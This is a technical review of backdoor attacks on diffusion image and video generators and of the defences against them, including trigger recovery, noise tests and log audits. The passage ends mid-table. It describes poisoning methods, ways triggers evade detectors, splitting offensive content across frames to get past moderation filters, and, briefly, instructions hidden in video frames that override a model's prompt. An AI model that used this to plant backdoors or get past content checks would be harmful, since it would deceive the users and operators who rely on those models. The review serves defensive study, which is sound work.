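In *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, Truong and Le, who also co-wrote the survey by Truong and colleagues, tested their own defence, PureDiffusion, on this problem. Their picture test flags a model if the recovered trigger makes its outputs at least five times more alike than usual. It caught only 52 per cent of models with three targets.

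### Removing the backdoor

A defender could simply delete a suspicious model, but would then lose a model that otherwise works well. Elijah tries to save it by training on the sum of three losses:

- ‖M_θ(ε + τ) − M_f(ε)‖, which pushes the prediction for triggered noise towards the one for clean noise
- ‖M_θ(ε) − M_f(ε)‖, which keeps the prediction for clean noise where it was
- the usual noise-prediction loss on clean images.

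M_θ is the model being repaired, and M_f is a frozen copy from before the repair. Without the frozen copy, training could also reduce the first loss by making the model treat clean noise as triggered.

The first two losses disabled the real trigger within 20 updates, but when An and colleagues searched the repaired model again, they found another pattern that produced the target. They added the third loss so they could train for longer without ruining ordinary pictures.

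The clean images can be a tenth of the original training set or the same number of images generated by the model. Both worked equally well, so a defender without training data can use the method. The generated images are safe because the model makes them from ordinary noise.

Elijah reduced the attack success rate to zero within five passes through the data. Fine-tuning on the same tenth of the clean data, without the other two losses, left the rate close to 100 per cent. This failure fits the averaging rule, since training on clean images almost never shows the model inputs from the triggered region.

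### The original results

An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, which covered three attacks (BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion), three types of diffusion model and 13 samplers. Elijah detected backdoors with 98 per cent accuracy for TrojDiff and 100 per cent for the other two attacks. Its removal step cut the attack success rate by 99 per cent on average, and FID rose by only 3 per cent.

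Results varied around that average. FID improved by 31 per cent for latent models of celebrity faces, but worsened by 17 per cent for score-based models and for models using faster samplers. Score-based models also kept a small part of the backdoor, as its success rate fell by 96 per cent.

The method also worked on BadDiffusion models with poison rates from 5 to 90 per cent, and on TrojDiff models whose trigger was a white square 3 to 9 pixels wide. It removed a backdoor from a model that fills in missing parts of pictures.

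The evidence on false alarms is more limited because the researchers used four fifths of the clean models to set up the detector, leaving only about 30 to test it on.

### Attackers who know the defence

An and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method in two ways. They first added Elijah's removal loss to the attack's training, so that the model would show no shift at the first step. They then trained the first step on clean data only and planted the backdoor in the later steps. Neither attempt produced a working backdoor.

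Both attempts targeted the first-step shift, so they provide little evidence about attackers who choose a harder trigger or target a varied class of pictures. Harder triggers have since proved to be a problem, including the optimized one in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*. *TooBad* also reports that its triggers evade current defences.

### PureDiffusion: searching over more steps

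Truong and Le's first paper on their method, *PureDiffusion*, applies Elijah's basic equation to several generation steps instead of only the first. The pattern must leave the expected trace at each of these steps, which gives the search more information.

This requires a value of λ for every step. For BadDiffusion, Truong and Le derive the same formula as d_t. A defender who can't see the model's noise schedule can measure the values by planting a backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the model. The formula does not depend on the trigger's appearance, so values measured with one trigger should also apply to another.

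The choice of λ probably explains little of the improvement. The formula still gives a λ of about 0.50 after 50 steps, the most steps that either version of PureDiffusion uses. Truong and Le's formula for TrojDiff also gives about half the shift in the noise, although the true multiple is about 0. They still recovered TrojDiff's triggers, which is further evidence that the search can succeed with the wrong λ.

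The first version used ten steps and tested ten combinations of trigger and target on CIFAR10. On average, PureDiffusion's recovered patterns produced the target 89 per cent of the time, the same as the real triggers, while Elijah's produced it 50 per cent of the time. The individual rates are all multiples of 6.25 per cent, which suggests that each test used only 16 pictures, so small differences mean little.

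The longer version of the paper adds a second search to refine the pattern so that different samples of noise lead the model towards the same picture. The first search produces patterns that set off the backdoor more often, and the second makes them look more like the real trigger. The whole search takes about 40 seconds on a fast graphics card.

Truong and Le then tested detection on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. With the original attacks' triggers, PureDiffusion classified every model correctly. With harder triggers, such as warning signs and a large stop sign, its accuracy was 95 per cent for BadDiffusion, 99 per cent for TrojDiff and 83 per cent for VillanDiffusion.

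PureDiffusion also examines the recovered pattern, an idea from *TERD*. For clean models, the search usually ends with a pattern close to zero, so a strong pattern is suspicious. This test caught 97 per cent of the models with three targets, but only 24 per cent of those whose trigger resembled ordinary noise. The picture test caught 97 per cent of the models with noise-like triggers. Flagging a model if it failed either test caught at least 97 per cent of each group.

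PureDiffusion does not repair the models it flags. Its search can also strengthen a known trigger, so the same technique is useful to attackers.

### Diff-Cleanse: searching for repeated pictures

*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) drops the equation and λ. Its search generates a batch of pictures from noise with a candidate pattern, uses an image-recognition network to measure how alike they are, and adjusts the pattern to make them more alike. The defender therefore doesn't need to know how the attack changed the network's predictions.

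However, some patterns make even a clean model produce similar images, usually plain colours or random-looking noise. Jiang and colleagues penalize images that have almost no detail or are as random as pure noise. Without this penalty, detection accuracy fell from at least 97 per cent to between 51 and 75 per cent, depending on the attack.

Elijah was tested on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, including TrojDiff models with a whole class as the target. It detected all of these class backdoors, and the recovered triggers produced the right class more than 70 per cent of the time. But the test used different similarity thresholds for counting pictures as alike: 0.75 for class targets and 0.9 for single pictures. A defender would not know which kind of target to expect and would have to try both thresholds, which could cause more false alarms.

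To remove a backdoor, Diff-Cleanse deletes the channels that matter much more for triggered noise than for ordinary noise. A channel is a part of the network that detects one kind of feature across the picture. Deleting 1 to 2 per cent of the network's channels was enough. Diff-Cleanse then fine-tunes the remaining network on pictures that the model itself generated, using the original network as a reference.

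The backdoor almost completely disappeared, and FID rose by 2.8 to 4.1 points. An ordinary pruning method, which deletes the channels that contribute least to clean pictures, had to remove 5 to 13 per cent of channels and raised FID by 4.4 to 8.5 points. Setting individual weights to zero worked poorly, and in one case the target began to appear in pictures made from ordinary noise.

Diff-Cleanse could remove a backdoor even when the recovered trigger rarely produced the target. A defender may still be able to use such a weak trigger to find the channels that respond to it. On CIFAR10 models, the search took between 2 and 8 minutes, pruning took about a minute and fine-tuning took about 40 minutes, compared with at least 18 hours to train a model from scratch.

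Jiang and colleagues also simulated an attacker who adds a training penalty to make the network respond similarly to clean and triggered noise. The strongest version of the penalty ruined the model's ordinary pictures. Diff-Cleanse still detected and removed the backdoor in the two weaker versions, but both used the same simple trigger, a grey square.

### Retests of Elijah

Both groups compared their methods with Elijah, and their results differ widely from the original ones. Its detection accuracy was:

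| Attack | An and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Truong and Le, usual triggers | Truong and Le, harder triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 100% | 100% | 75% | 33% |
| TrojDiff | 98% | 100% | 58% | 38% |
| VillanDiffusion | 100% | 50–100% | 28% | 28% |

In Truong and Le's tests, two thirds of the models had backdoors, so a detector that flagged every model would have had an accuracy of 67 per cent. Elijah scored lower in all but one case. In the BadDiffusion test with the usual triggers, it also flagged more than half of the clean models.

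The low scores for VillanDiffusion are consistent with the calculation above, but the calculation does not explain the perfect scores in the original study or the gap between the two retests on BadDiffusion. Detectors fitted to one collection of models may work poorly on another. Truong and Le chose the harder triggers to challenge existing methods, so the scores on those triggers probably exaggerate PureDiffusion's advantage.

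Removal was also less reliable in an independent test by Lin and colleagues. They measured how much Elijah increased the error between triggered pictures and the attacker's target, where a larger increase means better removal. The error rose by 0.34 for BadDiffusion and 0.13 for VillanDiffusion, but by only 0.04 for TrojDiff, where FID also worsened by 11.65 points. One likely reason is that a TrojDiff network already predicts plain noise when it sees the trigger, so the first removal loss has little to correct. TrojDiff's backdoor was also weak before removal, with an error of 0.07.

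Elijah can leave the defender with a lot of work even when it finds a trigger. When Aiken and colleagues ran it against their attack on models that generate training images, they had to search one class at a time and generate 512 pictures for each recovered trigger. A λ of 1.0 generally gave clearer triggers than 0.5, but many pictures were still too ambiguous to tell at a glance whether the model had a backdoor.

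## Testing the noise for a trigger: TERD and DisDet

Elijah and PureDiffusion examine a model before anyone uses it. A company that runs an image generator can also examine the starting noise for each image, because a noise trigger has to be present when generation begins. The simplest checks take a line or two of code and don't need the model.

### Adding up the squares

The noise array for a CIFAR10-sized picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. In ordinary noise each value has a variance of 1, so the squares of the values average 1 and add up to about 3,072. The standard deviation of this total is √(2 × 3,072), or about 78, so almost every array has a total between 2,800 and 3,350.

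When γ = 0.6, TrojDiff's blended noise is 0.4δ + 0.6ε, where δ is the trigger picture, with values from −1 to 1. The square of each noise value averages 0.16δ² + 0.36, which is at most 0.52, so the total over all 3,072 values averages at most about 1,597. That is 19 standard deviations below the normal total, so a cut-off near the middle of the gap, such as 2,400, would separate the two kinds of noise almost perfectly.

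BadDiffusion raises the total instead of lowering it, because it leaves the noise at full strength and adds the trigger on top. The increase equals the sum of the trigger's squared values. A trigger that shifts every value by 0.5 adds 768, or nearly ten standard deviations. A useful check therefore has to flag totals that are too high as well as too low.

The normal range also depends on the noise the model was built for. For a 16-frame clip, PYoCo's mixed noise at α = 1 has the same average total as independent noise, but the total varies about 2.2 times as much. An operator who used the limits for independent noise would reject many harmless arrays.

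### Why it helps to know the pattern

The sum of squares is a weak test for faint triggers. The example pattern in the section on BadDiffusion, which shifts 588 of the 3,072 values by 0.25, adds only about 37 to the total, less than half a standard deviation. With the cut-off halfway between the averages for clean and triggered noise, the test would be wrong about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

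A defender who knows which 588 values to look at can average only those, which makes the same shift about six standard deviations. A cut-off halfway between the clean and shifted averages would misclassify about one array in 740.

The general version of this test multiplies each noise value by the trigger's value at the same position and adds up the results. If r is the trigger, x is the noise and n is the number of values, adding the trigger moves the two tests by these amounts, in standard deviations:

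- known pattern, r · x: ‖r‖
- sum of squares, ‖x‖²: ‖r‖² / √(2n)

For a CIFAR10-sized array, the faint pattern would have to be about 3.6 times as strong to move the sum of squares by six standard deviations too. This disadvantage grows with image size, because every value the trigger doesn't change adds random variation to the sum.

The defender normally doesn't know the trigger pattern. Recovering it lets the defender use the strong test instead of the weak one, so trigger recovery is useful even to someone who doesn't intend to repair the model.

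### DisDet: comparing histograms

Sui, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *DisDet*, proposed a check that needs no recovered trigger but uses more information than the sum of squares. It sorts the values of an incoming noise array into 50 ranges, counts the share in each, and compares the result with the same histogram for clean noise. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two histograms:

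D = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

where p_i is the share of the incoming values in range i and q_i is the share of the clean ones. Identical histograms score 0.

A simplified version with two ranges, inside and outside −1 to 1, shows how this catches TrojDiff. About 32 per cent of ordinary noise values lie outside −1 to 1. If every trigger pixel is pure black or white, about 17 per cent of the blended values fall outside this range, because the attack has shrunk the random part. The score is then 0.83 × ln(0.83/0.68) + 0.17 × ln(0.17/0.32), or about 0.06.

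Clean noise doesn't score exactly 0 either, since two random arrays never have quite the same histogram. Sui and colleagues therefore measured many clean arrays and set the threshold at their average score plus three standard deviations, which lets 99.8 per cent of clean noise through. The average scores were:

| Noise | CIFAR10 | CelebA, 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| *Threshold* | 0.067 | 0.016 |
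| TrojDiff, Hello Kitty trigger | 0.183 | 0.165 |
| BadDiffusion, glasses trigger | 0.269 | 0.260 |

The CelebA threshold is lower because a larger array has a smoother histogram. The check caught all the triggered noise in these tests. The attack success rate for TrojDiff's horses fell from 90.1 per cent to zero, but the backdoor was still in the model and the rate fell only because the program blocked the triggered noise before generating anything from it.

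Both triggers in the table are large pictures. Sui and colleagues left out small patches, such as TrojDiff's white square, because they considered a patch a special case of blending and easier to see. A patch may be easier for a person to see, but it is harder to detect with a histogram. A square 3 pixels wide covers 27 of the 3,072 values. It lowers the sum of squares by about 5 and moves less than 1 per cent of the values in the histogram, so both checks would probably miss it.

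An operator could cover this gap by testing each small region separately. The 27 values inside the white square average about 0.9, while the average of 27 ordinary values has a standard deviation of only 0.19.

### TERD: cancelling the unknown coefficient

*TERD*, by Mo and colleagues, recovers a trigger and then uses it to test both the noise and the model. Its search doesn't assume, as Elijah does, that the network's first prediction contains half the trigger, because the share depends on the attack.

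Mo and colleagues remove the share from the problem by comparing two draws of noise. Suppose the trigger is −1 at some pixel and the two noise values there are 0.4 and −0.7. The network receives −0.6 and −1.7. Subtracting the true noise from each prediction leaves whatever share of the trigger the attack put there:

| Attack | Predictions | Left after subtracting the noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
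| BadDiffusion | −0.1 and −1.2 | −0.5 and −0.5 | 0 |
| TrojDiff | 0.4 and −0.7 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| VillanDiffusion, faster samplers | −0.6 and −1.7 | −1 and −1 | 0 |

(The TrojDiff row ignores the shrinking of the noise, which changes the inputs but not the right predictions.)

The difference is zero in every row, so the defender doesn't need to know which attack to expect. The search looks for a pattern r that minimizes

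‖ [M(x₁, t) − ε₁] − [M(x₂, t) − ε₂] ‖ − κ‖r‖

where M is the network, and x₁ and x₂ are noisy inputs made from the pattern and the two draws ε₁ and ε₂. The last term rewards stronger patterns, because a pattern of all zeros would otherwise be a perfect solution.

The noisy inputs should also contain a trace of the attacker's target, which the defender doesn't have, so the search works in two stages. The first stage uses only the noisiest 1 per cent of steps, where the target has almost disappeared, and replaces the target with random values. Mo and colleagues prove that the choice of replacement matters less as the noise increases. The second stage generates a picture from the rough trigger in ten quick steps, then improves the trigger using that picture as the target. This stage also uses steps near the clean end of the process.

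The two stages recovered the trigger more accurately together than either did alone. The average distance between the recovered trigger and the real one was 18.3 with both stages, compared with 21.9 with only the first and 23.6 with only the second.

In theory, however, the equation alone doesn't separate a clean model from a backdoored one, because an ideal clean network treats an added pattern as noise. In the example, such a network would also leave −1 and −1, just like the last row of the table. Mo and colleagues report that searches on clean models nevertheless end close to zero. This is probably because real networks respond erratically to patterns that weren't in their training data, so the two remainders differ more as the pattern gets stronger.

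### From a recovered trigger to a verdict

To judge an incoming noise array, TERD calculates how probable it is under two explanations: ordinary noise, or noise with the recovered trigger in it. It rejects the array if the second is more probable. For BadDiffusion, where the trigger leaves the spread of the noise unchanged, this comes down to the known-pattern test above, with a cut-off halfway between the two averages:

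reject if r · x > ‖r‖² / 2

The recovered trigger doesn't have to be exact. As long as it is closer to the real trigger than a blank array is, triggered noise falls on the correct side of the cut-off on average. This helps explain how the method could work well despite recovery errors of 20 or 30 on arrays like these.

TERD judges a model by measuring how far the recovered trigger would move each value of the noise from a standard Gaussian. If the trigger only shifts the mean, a shift of r gives a distance of r²/2. A trigger that covers the whole picture gives a high average distance, while a small patch gives a low average but a high variance, because the distance is large inside the patch and nearly zero elsewhere. TERD therefore checks both the average and the variance, which should be low for a clean model.

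Unlike Elijah, it does not use the generated images, so a backdoor that produces a class of varied images is in principle no harder to detect than one that produces a single image. The thresholds can be set using only clean models.

### The 100 per cent results

Mo and colleagues tested TERD on 100 clean and 120 backdoored CIFAR10 models for each comparison, with six combinations of trigger and target for each attack. TERD correctly classified every model, as well as every noise array in tests with 50,000 draws.

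The rate stayed at 100 per cent on larger images of faces, on score-based and consistency models, with triggers from 4 × 4 to 14 × 14 pixels, and with poison rates from 2 to 20 per cent. A detector trained on CIFAR10 models worked on models that generate faces without further training. Recovering a trigger took 11 to 24 minutes on one GPU, compared with 30 to 54 hours to train a model. Checking a noise array afterwards took less than 0.003 seconds, which is fast enough for a public service.

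Elijah did badly in the same tests. With TrojDiff, it classified every model the same way, clean or not. The comparison put Elijah at a disadvantage because both detectors were trained on backdoored models with a single trigger and target, and Elijah relies on features of the generated images that change with the target.

Mo and colleagues also weakened the triggers to see when TERD would fail. Detection suffered only when the trigger was extremely faint, and at that strength the attack also badly damaged the model's ordinary pictures. They concluded that an attacker could not evade TERD without revealing the backdoor. But they tested only fainter copies of the original triggers, and an attacker might try many other changes.

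### What the retests found

Truong and Le tested all three recovery methods in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* and again in *TooBad* (2026). Their results for VillanDiffusion models can be set beside the original claims:

| Defence | Developers' first claim | 2025 test, usual triggers | 2025 test, harder triggers | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
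| Elijah | 100% | 28% | 28% | 32% |
| TERD | 100% | 91% | 33% | 91% |
| PureDiffusion | (the 2025 test) | 100% | 83% | 100% |

TERD's original claim held up fairly well on the usual triggers in 2025, when TERD scored 97 per cent for BadDiffusion and 95 per cent for TrojDiff. With harder triggers, those figures fell to 41 and 77 per cent. Nearly all the errors were missed backdoors. TERD caught only 12 per cent of the BadDiffusion models with harder triggers and 6 per cent of the VillanDiffusion ones.

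The failures were also hard to predict. With a warning sign as the trigger, TERD's recovered pattern produced the target image 97 per cent of the time when the target was a cat, but never when it was a hat.

Elijah's score of 32 per cent in 2026 is more puzzling. The doubled correction for faster samplers can't explain it, because *TooBad* used a sampler for which VillanDiffusion reduces to BadDiffusion, and Elijah's assumption holds for BadDiffusion.

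The same two researchers ran both tests and developed the winning method, so the 2026 figures are not independent confirmation. They used a stop sign as the trigger for VillanDiffusion, which PureDiffusion had already handled well. Mo and colleagues had also planted their VillanDiffusion backdoors in a different type of diffusion model, which may explain part of the gap between 100 and 91 per cent.

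In the same 2026 test, triggers made to resemble ordinary noise reduced the detection rates of all three defences to zero. The paper also lists their accuracy as zero. Taken literally, this would mean that the defences misjudged every clean model too, so the figure probably covers only backdoored models. A detection rate of 100 per cent in one test applies only to the triggers used in it, and a clean result from any of these tools is weak evidence that a downloaded model is safe.

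Such a trigger must be detectable in principle, because the network has to distinguish triggered noise from ordinary noise. Otherwise it would also generate the target from ordinary noise. The network's weights therefore already contain a test for the trigger, but extracting it is difficult for the defender.

### Backdoor Sentinel: an audit without the weights

TERD needs the model's weights, which many companies will not show to an outsider. *Backdoor Sentinel* describes an audit in which the company keeps the weights private but gives the auditor a log of the noise predictions the model made while generating pictures. Every diffusion model computes these predictions anyway, so logging them takes little extra work.

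The auditor calculates how much the prediction changes from each step to the next:

change at step t = average of (ε̂_t − ε̂_{t−1})²

where ε̂_t is the predicted noise at step t. In ordinary generation the predictions change fairly smoothly. In the experiments, a triggered prompt caused a jump at certain steps, which the paper attributes to the model leaving its normal course and turning towards the attacker's target.

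To decide what counts as a jump, the auditor measures the changes for 500 clean prompts and calculates their average and standard deviation at every step. A single limit of three standard deviations would cause too many false alarms, because checking 30 steps would flag about 4 per cent of clean prompts if the changes followed a bell curve and were independent. The auditor therefore sets the limit at 2.5 standard deviations for steps where the predictions normally vary a lot, and raises it gradually to 6 for the steadiest steps.

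The experiments covered five backdoors in Stable Diffusion, with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, so guessing would be right half the time:

| Trigger | Effect of the backdoor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An invisible character in the prompt | Adds a fixed patch to the picture | 94% |
| A short, ordinary sentence in the prompt | Adds a fixed patch to the picture | 91% |
| A made-up word in the prompt | Replaces the whole picture | 96% |
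| The words "beautiful dog" | Turns the dog into a zebra | 74% |
| A special word for a dog toy | Turns the dog into the toy | 75% |

Accuracy averaged 86 per cent. The best competing method, which examines activity inside the network and so needs more access, averaged 75 per cent. Accuracy was lower on newer models. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which predicts a velocity instead of the noise, it was 77 and 85 per cent for the two patch backdoors.

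**All five triggers are in the text, not the starting noise.** The results therefore don't show that the audit can detect BadDiffusion or TrojDiff. The formulas give no particular reason to expect a jump with these attacks. BadDiffusion's correction, for instance, shrinks gradually throughout generation. Only an experiment could show whether the audit detects them.

The audit also judges individual prompts rather than the whole model, so the logs will look normal if nobody uses the trigger while the company is keeping them. The auditor also has to trust the company to hand over genuine logs, made with known settings. Accuracy fell sharply when the model was set to follow the prompt more or less strongly than in the clean baseline, so the auditor needs a separate baseline for each setting. Companies may hesitate to share detailed logs because they could help someone copy the model. *Backdoor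 Sentinel* suggests processing the logs in a sealed part of a computer that releases only the verdict, but leaves this for future work.

The company can begin a repair with one suspicious prompt. It has a language model write 100 longer versions of the prompt, generates a picture for each with both the suspect model and a second model, and retrains the suspect model at the stages of generation where the jumps occurred. The second model can have backdoors of its own, as long as it responds normally to that prompt. The repair took about three minutes and reduced the average success rate of four of the attacks from 85 to 1.5 per cent.

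### Generating the noise in-house

An operator can avoid most of the difficulty by generating the starting noise itself and accepting none from users. Outsiders then can't add a trigger to the noise, even one that would have passed a test. The operator doesn't have to recover the trigger, or even know that the model has a backdoor. There is only a small risk that the noise will contain the trigger by chance, because if that happened often, the backdoor would go off in ordinary use and people would notice.

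The protection depends on the operator using its own generation code and a trusted random number generator. TrojDiff assumes an attacker who can change that code, and DiffusionHijack works by corrupting the random number generator. Running the sum-of-squares test on noise from the operator's generator is still worthwhile because it takes almost no time and would catch crude tampering.

Many services let users choose a seed so that they can reproduce a picture, which gives them back a little control over the noise. A user who searches all 2³² seeds can typically find noise about six standard deviations towards a given pattern, as strong as the faint trigger in the earlier example. An operator can prevent this by combining the user's seed with a secret value before generating the noise. The same seed still gives the same picture, but outsiders can't work out its noise in advance.

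Testing the noise leaves other inputs open to triggers. Lin and colleagues classify backdoors by whether the trigger is in the text or in the noise, and five of the nine attacks in their comparison use only text. When a service edits or repairs uploaded pictures, its users also supply part of the network's input, and BadDiffusion worked through that input.

Aiken and colleagues describe an earlier attack, DevilDiffusion, that builds on noise triggers but doesn't require anyone to insert one during generation. Clean noise doesn't protect against this kind of backdoor, so the operator would have to look for unusual changes in the model's pictures.

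## Backdoors in video generators: from starting noise to prompts and controls

Customers of a commercial video generator can choose the prompt and often the first frame, but rarely the starting noise. This is probably why published backdoors in video models respond instead to words in a prompt, an object in front of a camera, or a player's movements in a generated world.

### What an outsider can reach

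Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API* lists the inputs developers can send to Veo, the company's video generator: a text prompt, a first and last frame, up to three reference pictures, an earlier Veo video to extend, and settings such as length and resolution. Some versions also accept a seed, but none accepts a noise array. Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash* describes a newer model that takes text, pictures, audio and video, and lets users edit the result by conversation. Cloudflare's *gen 4.5* lists the inputs for Runway's Gen-4.5 as a prompt, a picture, a seed, and the length and shape of the video.

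Most customers can influence the starting noise only through the seed, which determines the initial noise pattern in a diffusion model, according to Runware's *Seed*. Not every model accepts one. Gen-4.5 takes any whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295, so a customer can choose among about 4.3 billion noise arrays but can't add a pattern to any of them. As with image services, searching through the seeds could imitate only a very faint trigger. Without the service's code, the customer would also have to generate a video to test each seed. Veo is even harder to steer this way because, as Google warns, repeating a seed does not guarantee the same video.

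A backdoor is also easier to plant when its trigger is in the captions, pictures or recorded actions, because these are part of the training data, unlike the noise.

Research on noise triggers continues with *TooBad* (June 2026), which replaces the visible stamp of earlier attacks with a faint, optimized pattern blended into the whole image. But its experiments are on image models, and the main attacks on video models use inputs other than noise.

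### BadVideo: a target spread over time

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) presented *BadVideo*, which they describe as the first backdoor attack on text-to-video models. In their scenario, a customer downloads a public model and pays an outside company to fine-tune it. The company adds poisoned videos to the training data, and the customer accepts the model if it scores well on the usual quality measures. Anyone who then puts the trigger in a prompt gets a video with hidden content.

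The attack takes advantage of how little a prompt specifies. If a user asks for a man loading strawberries into a car, the model has to invent the street, the signs and the light. Wang and colleagues hid three kinds of target in these details:

- an offensive word, with each half in a different frame
- a billboard in the background whose political message gradually turns into an insult
- a scene whose mood gradually becomes disturbing.

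They attacked LaVie, which has 3 billion parameters, and Open-Sora 1.2, which has 1.1 billion. Each was fine-tuned on 1,000 videos, 200 of them poisoned. Volunteers and a language model that can view images then judged whether the triggered videos contained the target:

| Model | Target | Success, volunteers | Success, language model | FVD without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie | None (clean fine-tuning) | 0% | 0% | 327 |
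| LaVie | Split word | 92.3% | 84.3% | 353 |
| LaVie | Changing billboard | 91.6% | 86.5% | 342 |
| LaVie | Changing mood | 90.2% | 88.2% | 320 |
| Open-Sora | None (clean fine-tuning) | 0% | 0% | 311 |
| Open-Sora | Split word | 79.5% | 80.5% | 355 |
| Open-Sora | Changing billboard | 83.3% | 81.6% | 358 |
| Open-Sora | Changing mood | 93.5% | 96.4% | 312 |

LaVie's FVD was 394 before fine-tuning, so all three backdoored versions would look like improvements to the customer. BadDiffusion had the same advantage. Open-Sora started at 342, and the first two targets made its score slightly worse.

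In the language model's evaluation, 71 to 76 per cent of the triggered videos still matched their prompts. After clean fine-tuning, the figure was 79 per cent for LaVie and 90 per cent for Open-Sora.

Wang and colleagues put the cost of the attack at $6.33, which covers only the computing time to make 200 poisoned videos at 38 seconds each. It excludes fine-tuning, which the customer is already paying for in their scenario.

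Further training did not remove the backdoor. After up to 100 passes through a clean set a tenth the size of the original training data, the success rate was still above 80 per cent for every target. Noise triggers also survived further training in the Elijah paper, probably for the same reason. Scrambling the prompts didn't help either, because heavier changes destroyed the user's request before they disabled the backdoor.

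### Why one frame is not enough

Many filters for generated video check frames one at a time. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's Sora checked one frame per second. If an offensive word is split across frames, each part is inoffensive on its own, so such a filter can approve every frame of a video that it should have blocked.

The researchers measured this with GPT-4o, which they told to watch for harmful content that unfolds over time. It caught 2 per cent of the backdoored videos when shown one frame of each, 20 per cent with four frames, 25 per cent with eight and 52 per cent with sixteen. Checking a video took 2.8 seconds with one frame and 12.6 seconds with sixteen. Without that instruction, GPT-4o caught 12 per cent. Two models built for content moderation caught none, with or without the instruction.

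GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better. In the table, a language model given the attacker's target found it in 80 to 96 per cent of triggered videos, which suggests that seeing the content is not the main difficulty. A real filter has to decide what counts as harmful without knowing the target.

A check for anything the prompt didn't mention did worse, flagging 18 per cent of backdoored videos and 22 per cent of clean ones. This is unsurprising, since every generated video contains many details that the prompt didn't specify.

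The trigger, like the target, can be spread over time. *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition* (2023) describes an earlier attack on video classifiers. Its trigger is a combination of faint patterns in consecutive frames, and defences that examine each frame separately miss it.

### BadDreamer: a rider missing from the forecast

Some video models, called world models, predict how a scene will develop, and a self-driving system can use that prediction to plan its route. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) plants a backdoor that makes an oncoming delivery rider disappear from the prediction.

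The attack targets VaViM, an open-source model that predicts the next few frames from a car's front camera. A second model, VaVAM, plans the car's path from VaViM's internal representation of the scene. The attacker can add clips to VaViM's fine-tuning data, but can't alter VaVAM's training data or the software in the car.

In each poisoned clip, a rider in a yellow helmet appears in the four frames the model receives but not in the four it must predict. The researchers inserted the rider into real footage and left the later frames unaltered, so someone who inspected only those frames would find nothing wrong.

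In the main test, the rider was visible in all four input frames:

| Poison rate | Rider absent from all four predicted frames | Car continues when it should slow or stop | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

The clean model also lost the rider in nearly a fifth of the tests, so the backdoor does not explain every failure. All but one of these percentages match a whole number of clips out of 80, which suggests a small test set.

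Shuai and colleagues argue that the car drives on because the rider has vanished from the predicted future. The figures for the 2.5 per cent poison rate complicate this. The rider stayed in at least one predicted frame in 13.8 per cent of the tests, and subtracting the last column from the one before it shows that the car drove on in all of them. VaVAM works from the internal representation, not the finished pictures, so the representation may be corrupted even when the rider is still partly visible. **A person who checked only the predicted video could therefore miss a dangerous plan.**

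Ordinary quality tests would not have exposed the backdoor. At a poison rate of 5 per cent, the FID of the predicted frames improved from 29.5 to 22.8. The planning error, which is the distance between the real path and the closest of ten planned paths, fell from 37.2 to 33.8.

A more specific test might have worked better, because the backdoor also affected similar objects. A rider in blue disappeared in 34.2 per cent of tests and a yellow bicycle in 39.9 per cent. The researchers give no clean-model figures for these two objects, but the clean model lost the yellow rider only about half as often. A developer who routinely tested the model on many kinds of cyclist could have noticed a problem without knowing the trigger.

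The rider's persistence across the input frames also mattered. When the rider appeared in only some of them, the rate at which both failures occurred together fell from 86.2 to 64.8 per cent.

A trigger like this requires no access to the car's computer, and the attacker doesn't even need to be present, since an ordinary delivery rider might set it off. However, the researchers tested only one driving system and one trigger, and they did so by comparing planned paths with the right action in recorded scenes, without driving a car. They left defences to future work.

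Related studies examine attacks on robots and other agents. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes how instructions hidden in video frames override the user's prompt. Robots that learn from the resulting videos can acquire a backdoor, much as the sign classifier does in the attack by Aiken and colleagues. *TrojanWorld* (2026) examines whether an agent continues the attacker's chosen behaviour after the trigger leaves its view.

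### BadAction: a world that stops responding

In interactive video generation, the model produces a scene piece by piece while the user moves through it. *BadAction* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) uses these movements, an input that text-to-video models don't have, as a backdoor trigger. After a fixed sequence of four camera movements, the video freezes and stops responding to all further commands.

In this scenario, the attacker fine-tunes a public model and uploads the result for others to download. The attacker controls the training data and the loss, but not the software that later runs the model. The experiments used Astra, a flow-matching model, with 100 video clips for training and a poison rate of 37.5 per cent, far higher than in BadDreamer.

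The attack succeeded in 91.0 per cent of tests by an automatic measure and 89.6 per cent according to ten volunteers. The automatic measure counts a video as frozen if it changes no more from frame to frame than the steadiest of 100 ordinary videos. That definition is loose, so it matters that the volunteers' figure was similar.

Other triggers worked less well on the same model. Patterns in the first picture succeeded in 26 to 69 per cent of tests, and a word in the prompt succeeded in 30 per cent. A trigger that required the right movements, word and picture together had a success rate of 80.4 per cent by the automatic measure and 73.2 per cent according to the volunteers. Movements alone could set off the backdoor by accident, because the sequence consists of ordinary straight moves and turns. A combined trigger makes this less likely.

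Wu and colleagues conclude that the model still works well without the trigger. Its videos matched their descriptions almost as well as before, with a similarity score of 82.3 instead of 85.1, but its FVD worsened from 346 to 759. A customer who compared the FVD scores would have good reason to reject the backdoored model.

Any single frame of a frozen video looks normal, so a frame-by-frame filter would miss this target as well. It would still be easy to catch at runtime, because the operator's software tracks when the user is moving and could raise an alarm if the picture stays the same. A target that altered the scene more subtly would be harder to catch.

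### Which defences still work

The noise in all these attacks is ordinary, or absent. VaViM has no starting noise because it predicts a video as a sequence of coded pieces, as a language model predicts words. This rules out most of the defences that researchers developed for BadDiffusion and TrojDiff:

| Defence | What it examines | Use against triggers outside the noise |
|---|---|---|
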